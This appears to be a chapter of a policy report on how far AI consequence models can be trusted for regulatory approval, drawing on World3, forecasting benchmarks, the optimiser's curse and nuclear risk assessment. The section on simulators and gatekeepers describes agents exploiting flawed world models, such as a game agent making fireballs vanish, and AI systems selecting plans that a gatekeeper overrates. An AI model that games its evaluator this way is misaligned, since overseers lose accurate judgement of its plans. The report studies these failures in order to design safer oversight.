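Most of the models in the last table depend on assumptions about people, such as how much firms will invest, how many gangs will attack or what a rival developer will do. A regulator would have good reason to trust such assumptions if the same method had correctly predicted similar consequences before anyone knew the outcome. Modellers have been projecting the future of the whole world since the early 1970s, so the oldest models now have a record of about fifty years.

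### World3 and its critics

World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), is the best known of these models. An MIT group that included Donella and Dennis Meadows built it for the Club of Rome, a private research organisation, by extending Jay Forrester's earlier model. World3 connects population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources through feedback loops. In its standard run, industry grows until it has to spend more and more of its capital extracting the remaining resources. Too little is left for investment, output drops, food and medical care become scarce, and population falls during the twenty-first century.

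The standard run began with enough resources for 250 years at 1970 rates of use. How long they would last depends on g, the yearly growth in use:

years = ln(1 + 250 × g) / g

Resources that would last 250 years at a constant rate of use last 71 years if use grows by 3% a year, and 125 years if recycling and substitutes hold growth to 1%. Geologists can help to estimate the 250-year figure, but the growth rate depends on prices, inventions and what people choose to buy.

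In "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" (1973), Nordhaus complained that Forrester's earlier model had 43 variables but no relationships drawn from data. One relationship made births rise with living standards, although birth rates had generally fallen as countries grew richer. *The debate on World dynamics* (Forrester, Low and Mass, 1974) objected that Nordhaus had compared a single link in the model with data in which many influences operate at once. That is a fair point about how to test a link, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence for this one. Forty years later, Pindyck made nearly the same complaint about the damage functions in integrated assessment models, including Nordhaus's own.

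The planner Douglass Lee was harsher about a different group of models in "Requiem for Large-Scale Models", also from 1973. These were the large computer models of cities that American planners had built to forecast land use, housing and traffic. Lee concluded that they had achieved none of their goals, and that for each goal there was either a cheaper way to reach it or a more useful question to ask. The models were built to serve too many purposes at once, yet were too coarse for the decisions planners faced. He advised planners to start from a particular policy problem and build only simple models. A regulator could follow this advice by first deciding which approval the model has to inform.

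Some of the disappointment came from unrealistic expectations. Meadows, in *Computer Modeling*, recalls a woman who had heard about the world model and telephoned MIT to ask it where to find her dog. But the modellers encouraged some of these expectations themselves. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how suitable their model was for guiding policy.

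### What fifty years of data can show

Later researchers compared World3's scenarios with what happened. Turner (2008) found that data for 1970 to 2000 matched the main features of the standard run, which ends in collapse around the middle of this century, and fitted the more hopeful scenarios poorly. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used a later version of the model and found that two scenarios fitted best. Both showed growth stopping within a decade or so, followed by collapse in one and a decline softened by new technology in the other.

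In these comparisons, World3 tracked several decades of growth reasonably well, better than many of its critics expected. The comparisons can't show whether it is right about the collapse, because the scenarios follow similar paths until about 2020 and separate only afterwards, so the earlier data barely distinguish them. Herrington found that the differences in fit between scenarios were rarely large. The choice of data also matters, and Nebel and colleagues think that different comparison methods and model versions may explain why Turner and Herrington favoured different scenarios.

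Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted World3's parameters to fit the data better. The new version still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, though most peaks are somewhat higher and come a few years later. This shows that the collapse does not depend on the original parameter values. However, the recalibration keeps World3's equations, so it can't test whether they describe a real turning point. The next ten years will be a much better test than the last fifty, because the model now predicts a change of direction.

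### From family histories to AI forecasters

A better test of social prediction keeps the outcomes hidden until everyone has submitted an answer. The Fragile Families Challenge, which reported its results in 2020, did this with data on 4,242 American families. Researchers had followed the children from birth, and they gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables covering the years up to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15. The teams did only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables. Their best predictions explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and about 5% for the other outcomes, such as eviction.

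An approval model usually needs totals, which are easier to predict than individual lives. AI systems have also become much better at forecasting public events. Researchers often grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A 70% forecast for an event that then happens scores 0.09. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in 2025 the best language model on the ForecastBench benchmark scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically level with them by July 2026.

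The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring improving AI systems against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that entrants were given the market price on questions taken from prediction markets, and that none had reliably beaten it by August 2026.

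Live tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts. The forecasting platform Metaculus asks AI systems ("bots") and ten professional forecasters the same questions before the events happen. In spring 2026, both groups answered the same 99 questions, from a set that included how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. The table combines those results with the ones in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the professionals did better.

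| Season | Score of the best bots as a team | Did professionals win clearly? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

This is strong evidence that AI can match skilled people on questions that resolve within months and resemble earlier ones. Live questions matter because the answers to old ones may be in a model's training data. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites a test in which models told to ignore an outcome in their training data still forecast very differently from models trained without it.

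There is much less evidence about the accuracy of long-term forecasts. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But superforecasters had typically put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts had typically put it at 3%. The groups' short-term accuracy gives a regulator no reason to prefer either estimate.

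### Rare events and interventions in simulated worlds

History happens only once, so nobody can check whether an event that didn't happen had a 2% chance, but a simulation can be rerun many times. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used a city-building game, a strategy game and an epidemic model in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They stopped each simulation partway, gave 24 language models a written report on its state, and asked what would happen next. Then they reran the simulation from that point, typically 1,000 times, to estimate the true probabilities.

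The table shows how many of the AI models beat a simple rule. For most tasks, the rule was to predict whatever usually happened in other runs of the same simulator.

| Task | City | Strategy game | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a chance of 5–95% | 17 of 24 | 0 of 24 | – |
| Events with a chance of 5% or less | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 | – |
| Future quantities, such as population | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
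| Updating on a fact about the future | – | 0 of 24 | – |
| Effect of a vaccination campaign | – | – | 23 of 23 |

The simple rule in the last row ignored the vaccine, which makes the result look more impressive than it is. Without any vaccine, only seven models beat the standard textbook equations for an epidemic, which anyone could have calculated from the same report. In the strategy game, when a new fact mattered, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time, but by the wrong amount.

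In the city, rare events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. A gatekeeper that relied on these forecasts would refuse many safe actions. In other settings, the models' forecasts were too low. Results should exceed the models' 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time, but they did so in 56% of cases 150 turns ahead in the strategy game and in 82% of cases 20 weeks ahead in historical measles outbreaks.

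More capable models may not fix this. In May, *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reported that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts when growth was fast and might suddenly stop, because they set their upper estimates too high. In November, members of the same team found that more capable models did better at every horizon in the same strategy game, and that upper estimates were too low. Until someone explains the difference, a regulator can't simply add a safety margin in one direction.

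Some of the errors may be due to how the test was designed. The models saw only a partial report on each world, and Lee and colleagues asked for the lowest reasoning setting where they could. Still, a regulator would also have incomplete information about the real world.

### Simulated people and real experiments

Approval decisions depend on what an action changes, so the most relevant evidence comes from randomised trials. These trials measure a treatment's effect by comparing people who received it with people who didn't, and researchers can ask an AI to predict that effect beforehand. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of recent studies, nearly all of them randomised, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations,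 which would be less than one point on an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Its average squared error was about half that of always predicting no effect.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can predict the effects of social interventions, but it has limits. Vivalt extracted 14,103 questions from the plans and could use only 1,459, mostly because many did not match a clear result in the finished paper. The trials also cover only policies that researchers could test on a limited group of people.

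A second method simulates each participant and compares the simulated groups. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on two trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in Ghana and one in Sweden. A payment of 200 kronor (about $20) raised vaccination in the Swedish comparison sample by 4.7 percentage points. Four AI models trained on related studies predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

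A simulated population can resemble a real one and still respond wrongly to an intervention (*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, 2026). Training the models on a fifth of the trial's own participants made the simulated vaccination rates realistic, but the predicted effects followed that small sample, including its chance errors. The payment appeared to raise vaccination by only 1.6 points in the sample, and the models trained on that sample alone predicted 1.6 to 2.8. In Sweden, the models became fairly good at predicting who would get vaccinated, but a regression on four attitude questions did just as well.

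The two results are compatible. Batistoni and colleagues used older or smaller models than Vivalt did, and their trials were too small to distinguish a good forecast from a forecast of no effect. Vivalt also averaged over many studies. A low average error is encouraging for someone ranking fifty policies, but a regulator deciding one case needs to know whether the forecast for that case is one of the inaccurate ones.

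### Why good forecasts do not validate a consequence model

A model might predict 1,000 serious ransomware attacks next year if a developer releases an AI system and 950 if it doesn't. If the developer releases it and there are 1,010 attacks, the forecast was off by only 1%. But nobody can observe the year without the release, in which there might have been 950 attacks, 800 or 1,010. The release could have caused 60 attacks, 210 or none, and the accuracy of the forecast doesn't narrow this down.

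Ordinary forecasting scores change little when a forecaster gets a treatment effect wrong. Batistoni and colleagues calculate that an effect of five percentage points changes the Brier score by only about 0.002, so a forecaster could miss the effect completely and stay near the top of a leaderboard.

Scores are even less sensitive to rare disasters. If a disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance and a forecaster puts the chance at zero, the expected Brier score worsens by one in a million. A clean record is also weak evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of disaster is below one in 10,000 per release, a regulator would need about 30,000 comparable releases without a disaster.

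People also react to what a model predicts. If a regulator publishes a forecast of attacks on hospitals, the hospitals may improve their defences and the attacks may fail. The forecast would then look wrong because the hospitals had acted on it. People adjust to new policies too, and in the 1970s the economist Robert Lucas warned that patterns observed under one policy may therefore disappear under another. Companies that trust a gatekeeper to stop dangerous AI might spend less on their own security, and a model fitted to their earlier behaviour would overestimate how well they could withstand an attack.

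An approval model adds another difficulty because its forecast affects which outcome people can observe. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes forecasts for the option people choose, which they can check, from forecasts for the options they reject. If a model predicts disaster and the regulator refuses the release, no one finds out whether the prediction was right. A model that predicted disaster for every system would stop every release, so its predictions would never be tested.

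### What climate physics can check

Climate modellers can avoid some of these problems, at least for temperature. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with later measurements. Ten matched the observed warming. The number rose to 14 when they allowed for differences between the assumed and actual greenhouse gases and other influences.

James Hansen's 1988 projection overestimated warming, mainly because people released less methane and fewer CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, than it assumed. An international treaty had cut CFCs. Because researchers had measured both the gases and the temperature, they could tell that the social assumption was wrong and the physics about right.

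Researchers can check a model's temperature projections against later measurements, but they can't check its estimates of economic damage this way. In 2100 economists will be able to measure the world's output, but they still won't know what it would have been without warming. They have to infer the difference from other evidence, such as the effects of past weather. A record of accurate temperature projections is therefore a reason to trust DICE's temperature projections, but it doesn't support DICE's damage function.

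AI modellers could copy part of the climate method by recording separate predictions of what a system can do, how many people will use it, how they will use it and how much harm will follow. If the overall forecast turned out wrong, they could then find the faulty step. Checking the prediction of harm would still require a comparison with a world without the system.

### What would support the optimistic reply?

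This evidence may soon be out of date. The best bots lost heavily to professionals in mid-2025 but nearly matched them a year later, and Vivalt's newest model was also the most accurate. Better AI could read far more research than any team of modellers, propose causes they had missed, revise the model every day and run more trials.

The other part of the reply, from Ammann, is that a reliable bound on behaviour can be enough. The evidence for this is mixed. Vivalt's 80% ranges contained roughly 80% of results. In Lee and colleagues' strategy game, AI models' 90% ranges contained between 22% and 77% of outcomes, depending on the model. Bounds seem to be reliable for familiar kinds of trial but not for long-range forecasts of a world in which many players interact.

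A convincing test would use real decisions that regulators can reverse. Before a developer introduced a new AI service, testers would record the model's prediction of its effect in each region and an upper bound on the harm. A lottery would decide which regions got the service first. The other regions would show what happened without it, provided that little harm spread between regions. Testers would show the forecast to people in half the regions to measure how they react to it. The model would have to predict the effects of services unlike those in its training data more accurately than simple rules, such as assuming no effect or the same effect as last time.

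If the model stated bounds that harm should exceed at most 5% of the time, 59 independent trials in which harm stayed within those bounds would support the claim with 95% confidence. For a rate of 1%, it would take about 300 trials. Simulated worlds could add cases too rare or dangerous to try. Lee and colleagues suggest withholding some of a simulator's rules to see whether models can work out how an unfamiliar world behaves.

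Success would be a good reason to let the consequence model help approve similar services, at a similar scale and over a similar period. It would be much weaker evidence about publishing a powerful AI model's weights, because people can copy weights across any border and no lottery can keep them from half the world.

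## What goes wrong when plans are selected by the model?

A gatekeeper's model would face a harder test than a forecasting tournament, where the organisers choose the questions, because an AI would usually submit the plan that scored best out of many. Choosing the best score favours plans that the model overrates as well as good plans. A model can therefore be accurate about ordinary plans but much too optimistic about the ones it has to judge.

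### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In its simplest example, an analyst compares three options that are each worth exactly zero. The estimates have independent errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. No individual estimate is biased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect its true value to fall 0.85 short of the estimate.

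Bidders in auctions have the same problem, since the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money.

The winning plan's error grows with the number of options. Suppose an AI compares 100 equally good plans, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The error for any one plan has a 99.3% chance of staying below 2.46 standard deviations, but the chance that all 100 do is 0.993^100, or about a half. The largest error averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the winning plan looks that much better than it is.

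Selecting plans by their model scores can make a strict limit much weaker. If every plan exceeds the limit by two standard deviations, the gatekeeper will pass a randomly chosen one by mistake only 2.3% of the time. But with 100 such plans, there is a 90% chance that at least one would pass, and the AI would submit the one with the best score.

Selection does some good when plans differ in quality, as they usually do. In the last two columns of this table, the plans' true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of one, the same as the errors.

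| Plans compared | Overstatement if all plans are equally good | Winner's score if plans differ | Winner's true value if plans differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Smith and Winkler recommend pulling every score towards the average for plans of that kind, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The fraction of the score to keep is V / (V + E), where V is the variance of the plans' true values and E is the variance of the errors. In the table both are 1, so an analyst who halves every score will be right on average. The curse is mild when one option is clearly better. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original figures gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are spaced three standard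 deviations apart. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the best correction also depends on its purpose. A gatekeeper needs an accurate value for the winning plan, whereas an operator may care more about not missing a better one.

To apply the correction, the analyst has to know E, which is rarely the same for every plan. Selecting by score tends to pick the plans that the model predicts least accurately. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of one unit for 50 familiar plans and three units for 50 unfamiliar ones. If all 100 plans are equally good, the plan with the highest score will almost certainly be an unfamiliar one, and its score will overstate its value by nearly seven units on average.

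### Carbon removal in climate scenarios

Climate modellers ran into a related problem when they used detailed process IAMs to find the cheapest way to meet a temperature target. Many of the cheapest paths exceeded the carbon budget, the total emissions the target allows, and removed carbon dioxide from the air later. They relied especially on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which involves burning plants for power and burying the carbon dioxide the plants had absorbed.

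*Open discussion of negative emissions is urgently needed* (van Vuuren, Hof and colleagues, 2017) reports that nearly all scenarios for limiting warming to 2 °C used carbon removal, although investment in it was small. In scenarios from five models, net removal averaged 14% of a budget of around 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues, 2019). For a budget of around 400 billion tonnes, in line with 1.5 °C, the average was 91%, or roughly nine years of emissions at the 2016 rate.

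Removal looked cheap partly because it came late and process models discount future costs, typically at 5 or 6% a year. Suppose that cutting a tonne now costs $60 and removing one in 60 years will cost $500. The present cost of the removal is $27 at a 5% rate, so the model postpones the cut, but at 2% it is $152, so the model schedules the cut now. Emmerling and colleagues tested this effect in the WITCH model with a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes. Lowering the rate from 5% to 2% reduced net removal from 46% of the budget to 16% and raised the carbon price needed today from $21 to $55 a tonne.

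The effect of the discount rate also depended on which technologies were available. When WITCH included both BECCS and machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air, each extra percentage point in the discount rate raised net removal by 11.7% of the budget. With neither, the increase was only 1.6%.

An error in the assumed cost of removal could therefore be expensive. If removal in the example cost $1,500 instead of $500, its present cost at 5% would be $80, and cutting emissions for $60 would have been cheaper. By the time anyone found out, the extra carbon dioxide would be in the air. The optimiser's curse only partly explains why the plans rely on late removal, because a high discount rate favours it even if every cost estimate is right. But nobody had run BECCS on anything like this scale, and a search for the lowest cost favours any technology whose difficulties the modellers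 have left out.

Anderson and Peters (2016), in *The trouble with negative emissions*, called reliance on carbon removal an "unjust and high-stakes gamble". One of their objections was the land required, which Climate Central (2016) reported as twice the area of India. They supported research into removal but wanted governments to plan as if it would never work on a large scale. If it did work, governments could aim for a lower temperature.

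Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016) reprints a reply from Lackner and colleagues, who favoured keeping carbon removal among the options. They saw no evidence that hopes of removal had delayed emission cuts, since countries already had a motive to let others do the work. Anderson and Peters answered that scenarios without removal include considerably less fossil fuel use, which is good evidence about the models but not about governments. Their planning advice still holds, because a government loses little by cutting early if removal later succeeds, but cannot undo a delay if removal fails.

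The modellers accepted some of this. Van Vuuren and colleagues wanted an open debate about carbon removal, but warned that meeting the Paris targets would require it unless policy decisions were made early. Emmerling and colleagues recommended lower discount rates. Some newer scenarios apply the carbon budget only until emissions reach net zero, instead of over the whole century, so the model can't exceed the budget and remove the excess later. Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2020), in *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets*, found in two models that the amount of net removal depends largely on how the modeller specifies the target.

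### Agents that learn inside a simulator

Machine learning researchers often train an agent inside a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. This is faster and safer than trial and error in the real world. But the agent learns whatever raises its score in the simulator, which can include behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, showed this problem with a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. They trained a simulator on 10,000 rounds of random play, then trained an agent inside it to survive for up to 2,100 time steps. A temperature setting controlled how much randomness the simulator added.

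| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agent with a nearly perfect score in the simulator did no better in the real game than random play, which scored 210, so it had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, so anything the agent did looked safe. In other runs, the agent found ways of moving that made fireballs vanish as they formed. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made such tricks unreliable, and the agent's real score rose more than fivefold. Too much randomness made the simulated game too hard to learn from.

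Simulators have improved enormously since then, but the problem remains. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*GroundedDream*, 2026) used video models to predict whether a robot arm would complete its task. Two existing models consistently overestimated success, especially for the weakest versions of the robot's control program. Training recordings mostly show successes, so a model has few failures to learn from. Liu and colleagues added recordings of failures and trained the model to match what happened after each sequence of actions. On four tasks with a real robot, training in the uncorrected simulator raised the success rate by 8 percentage points, compared with 20 for the corrected one. A gatekeeper whose model had learned mostly from successful plans might likewise overrate the worst ones.

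*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that practically any imperfect model will rank some worse behaviour above a better one when an agent has a wide enough range of possible behaviour. The proof doesn't imply that the mistake will be large, and some experiments are reassuring. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners and found that they were all too optimistic by about the same amount. It found no sign that the stronger optimiser exploited the model more. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes office-software agents that did better after training in a simulator than after training in the real environment, but it also warns that simulators drift from reality as agents reach unfamiliar situations.

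A regulator can't tell from a model's accuracy on ordinary plans which of these cases applies. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) proposes a better test. The tester gives an optimiser a fixed amount of computing power, lets it use the model to choose behaviour, and measures the results in reality or in a trusted simulator.

### Why an AI is a harder case than the climate

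The atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide the same way regardless of what an IAM predicts. Climate modellers use a model to select a path only when they ask it for the cheapest one, and they publish that path for critics to examine. An AI that proposes plans to a gatekeeper may select them itself, from a far larger set. Its developers may also train it on which plans passed. If the training rewards approval, it will strengthen good planning, but it will also strengthen any habit that happens to get plans approved because of the model's errors. None of this requires an intent to deceive, and the agent in the fireball game had none.

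A gatekeeper that relies on proofs is better protected if its world model is a sound overapproximation. A true bound on harm holds for every plan, so it still holds for the best-scoring plan out of a million. Statistical bounds are more fragile, because if each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the bounds on 100 plans all hold is only 0.6%.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to score each plan pessimistically. But for the bounds on 100 plans to all hold at once with 95% confidence, the gatekeeper would have to raise its safety margin from about 1.6 standard deviations to about 3.3, and it would then reject many good plans.

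*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried a gentler form of pessimism on robot tasks. It multiplied each reward by 1 − α × H, where H estimates how unreliable the simulator's prediction is. The average success rate in tests rose from 49% to 64%, compared with 61% for the best rival method. An α of 0.3 worked best for two groups of tasks and an α of 1 for the third. If α is too low, the simulator's errors mislead the robot, and if it is too high, the robot loses useful experience. Chen and colleagues could try several values and count the successes, but a regulator can't do that when a failure would be catastrophic. More generally, an agent that stays where its model is reliable gives up any improvement it could find elsewhere, as *SAFER* (2026) points out in a study of self-driving cars.

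A regulator could instead limit how many plans the AI may compare. Cutting the number from 100 to 10 reduces the overstatement from 2.5 to 1.5 standard deviations if the plans are equally good. But if they differ as in the earlier table, the winner's true value also falls, from 1.8 to 1.1. The limit should count every plan the AI compared using the model's scores, including those it didn't submit. An operator can also restrict the kind of plan. *Back on Track* (2026) keeps a robot's planner close to its usual actions, which reduces but does not eliminate exploitation of the model.

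In theory, scoring the chosen plan with a second model removes the overstatement if the second model's errors are independent of the first's, because the second score is then right on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the overstatement remains. The operator also has to limit how often the AI can revise a plan in response to the second score, or the second model becomes part of the selection.

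Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found that a model used to select a plan and a separate model used to evaluate it can both overrate it. They simulated a scheme that assigns refugees to cities to help them find work, designed so that no assignment could beat a random one. A standard evaluation method still showed gains of about 60%. They also proved that large false gains can appear even when the two models learn from separate data, because both can be biased in the same way. Of 55 recent management papers that reported gains from data-driven decisions, 53 relied on a predictive model to evaluate the decisions.

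Bastani and colleagues prefer evidence from people who were sent by chance to the place the algorithm would have chosen for them. Researchers behind one of the real refugee schemes have since shown that the scheme's gains are real, using a method that avoids predictive models. This kind of check needs data from randomised decisions, which a regulator won't have for a new kind of plan.

People can also review the model's predictions. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) trained simulators on judgements of which of two imagined sequences was more realistic. It took about a million judgements to match what a simulator learned from 1,000 real steps. In a ten-by-ten maze, 1,600 judgements raised accuracy from 88% to 97% when they were concentrated on cases where the simulator was least certain, compared with 93% when they were spread evenly. A program that knew the right answers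 did the judging, so people would probably do worse.

A wrong forecast of how ten million households will respond to a message may look reasonable, whereas anyone can see that a simulated robot shouldn't pass through a wall. For social predictions, reviewers would do better to find the assumption the winning plan depends on most, then have the modeller repeat the selection without it. Emmerling and colleagues did something similar when they ran WITCH without the removal technologies. Such reviews take time, and reviewers will miss any faulty assumption they don't think to question.

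Small, reversible steps reduce the need for long predictions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formula for how many steps ahead a planner can look without a large ranking mistake:

H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε / δ)]

Here δ is the model's largest error in the probability of any event at the next step, and ε, the tolerance for ranking mistakes, is measured in units of the most a plan can gain in one step. With ε at 1, the planner can look ahead about 11 steps if δ is 1%, 33 if it is 0.1%, and 101 if it is 0.01%. To look roughly ten times as far ahead, it needs a model 100 times as accurate. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only a small gap between predicted and actual rewards on one task, and attributed this mainly to predicting only a short way ahead and replanning at every step.

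Small steps are slow, and some effects appear only at full scale. Governments could build a few large BECCS plants before relying on the technology to remove hundreds of billions of tonnes of CO2. They would learn what each plant costs to run, but not what happens to food prices when bioenergy crops cover twice the area of India.

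## How do other approval systems use consequence models?

Nuclear regulators have used models for decades to judge accidents that have rarely happened, so they offer the closest working precedent for AI approval. Drug regulators rely mainly on trials. In climate policy, British officials stopped using damage estimates for most purposes in 2009 and worked backwards from an emissions target instead.

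### How engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown

Engineers use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a power cut, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the smaller failures that could cause it. According to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the US missile programme.

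Suppose that a reactor loses its outside power once every 20 years on average. (These figures are invented.) Either of two diesel generators can replace it, and each has a 2% chance of failing to start. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.04% of the time. There is also a 0.1% chance that contaminated fuel stops both, which brings the total to about 0.14%. If operators then fail one time in ten to restore power before the reactor core overheats, the yearly chance of core damage from this cause is

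0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 0.000007,

or about one in 140,000. Without the fuel problem it would be one in 500,000. Engineers call the bad fuel a common-cause failure, and here it accounts for most of the risk.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* sets out the full method in three levels. Level 1 adds up the frequencies of all accident sequences that would damage the core. Level 2 estimates how often radioactivity would then escape from the plant. Level 3 estimates the injuries, cancers and contaminated land that would follow, which depend on the wind, the rain, how many people live nearby and how quickly they leave.

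### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, had tried cruder methods first. A 1957 study estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people, and experts in a poll put the yearly chance at about one in a million per reactor. The commission's staff considered two estimates from the 1960s useless. One contractor's figures implied a major accident every 500 years of reactor operation, while a second method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion.

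In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, to estimate the risk of reactor accidents more rigorously. Nearly 60 experts worked on the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, which came out in 1975. The draft put the yearly chance of a meltdown at about one in 17,000 per reactor. With 1,000 reactors, that would mean a meltdown about every 17 years, compared with one every thousand years under the old figure of one in a million. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, but regulators had concentrated on much larger and more dramatic breakdowns.

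The study's summary compared these uncertain figures with well-measured risks such as air crashes, to show that nuclear power was safe. Critics attacked it so fiercely that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation, appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error. The group couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The study had too little data and handled common-cause failures badly, which could make reactors look too safe. But it didn't account for operators improvising during an accident, which could make reactors look too dangerous.

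*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an industry review by Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study's average estimate was probably 12 times too high, but agreed that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. People who disagreed about how safe reactors were could therefore agree that the study had claimed too much precision.

Lewis and colleagues considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, for example to direct research and inspections towards the largest risks. They objected to using the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable. They also thought no set of fault trees could be complete, so an analyst could at most show that the omissions were probably small. One member doubted that the method could give much confidence even that the risk of a meltdown was low.

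In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Small leaks and human error were among the dangers the study had ranked highly, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting them. The model's ranking of risks was useful even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable.

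### Calculated risk as one input

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually adopted what it calls risk-informed decisions. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), explains how this works when an operator wants to change a licensed plant. The change should comply with existing rules, unless the operator is asking for an exemption. It should preserve safety margins and "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection, so that safety never depends on just one. Any increase in risk should be small, and the operator should monitor the results.

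The guide gives numbers only for the increase in risk. A large early release is one that happens before people nearby have had time to leave.

| Increase in core damage, per reactor per year | Increase in large early releases, per reactor per year | The NRC's usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the change, usually without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
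| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Considers it only if the plant's totals are below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for releases |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1 million | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose the operator in the earlier example wants to test the generators less often, which would raise each one's chance of failure from 2% to 3%. The yearly chance of core damage would rise by 2.5 in a million, which puts the change in the middle row. But less testing might also let bad fuel go unnoticed. If that raised the chance of a shared failure from 0.1% to 0.3%, the total increase would be 12.5 in a million, which would put the change in the bottom row. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects operators to look for reasonable alternative assumptions that would make a result unacceptable, and either explain why those assumptions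 don't apply or show that the plant would still meet the guidelines.

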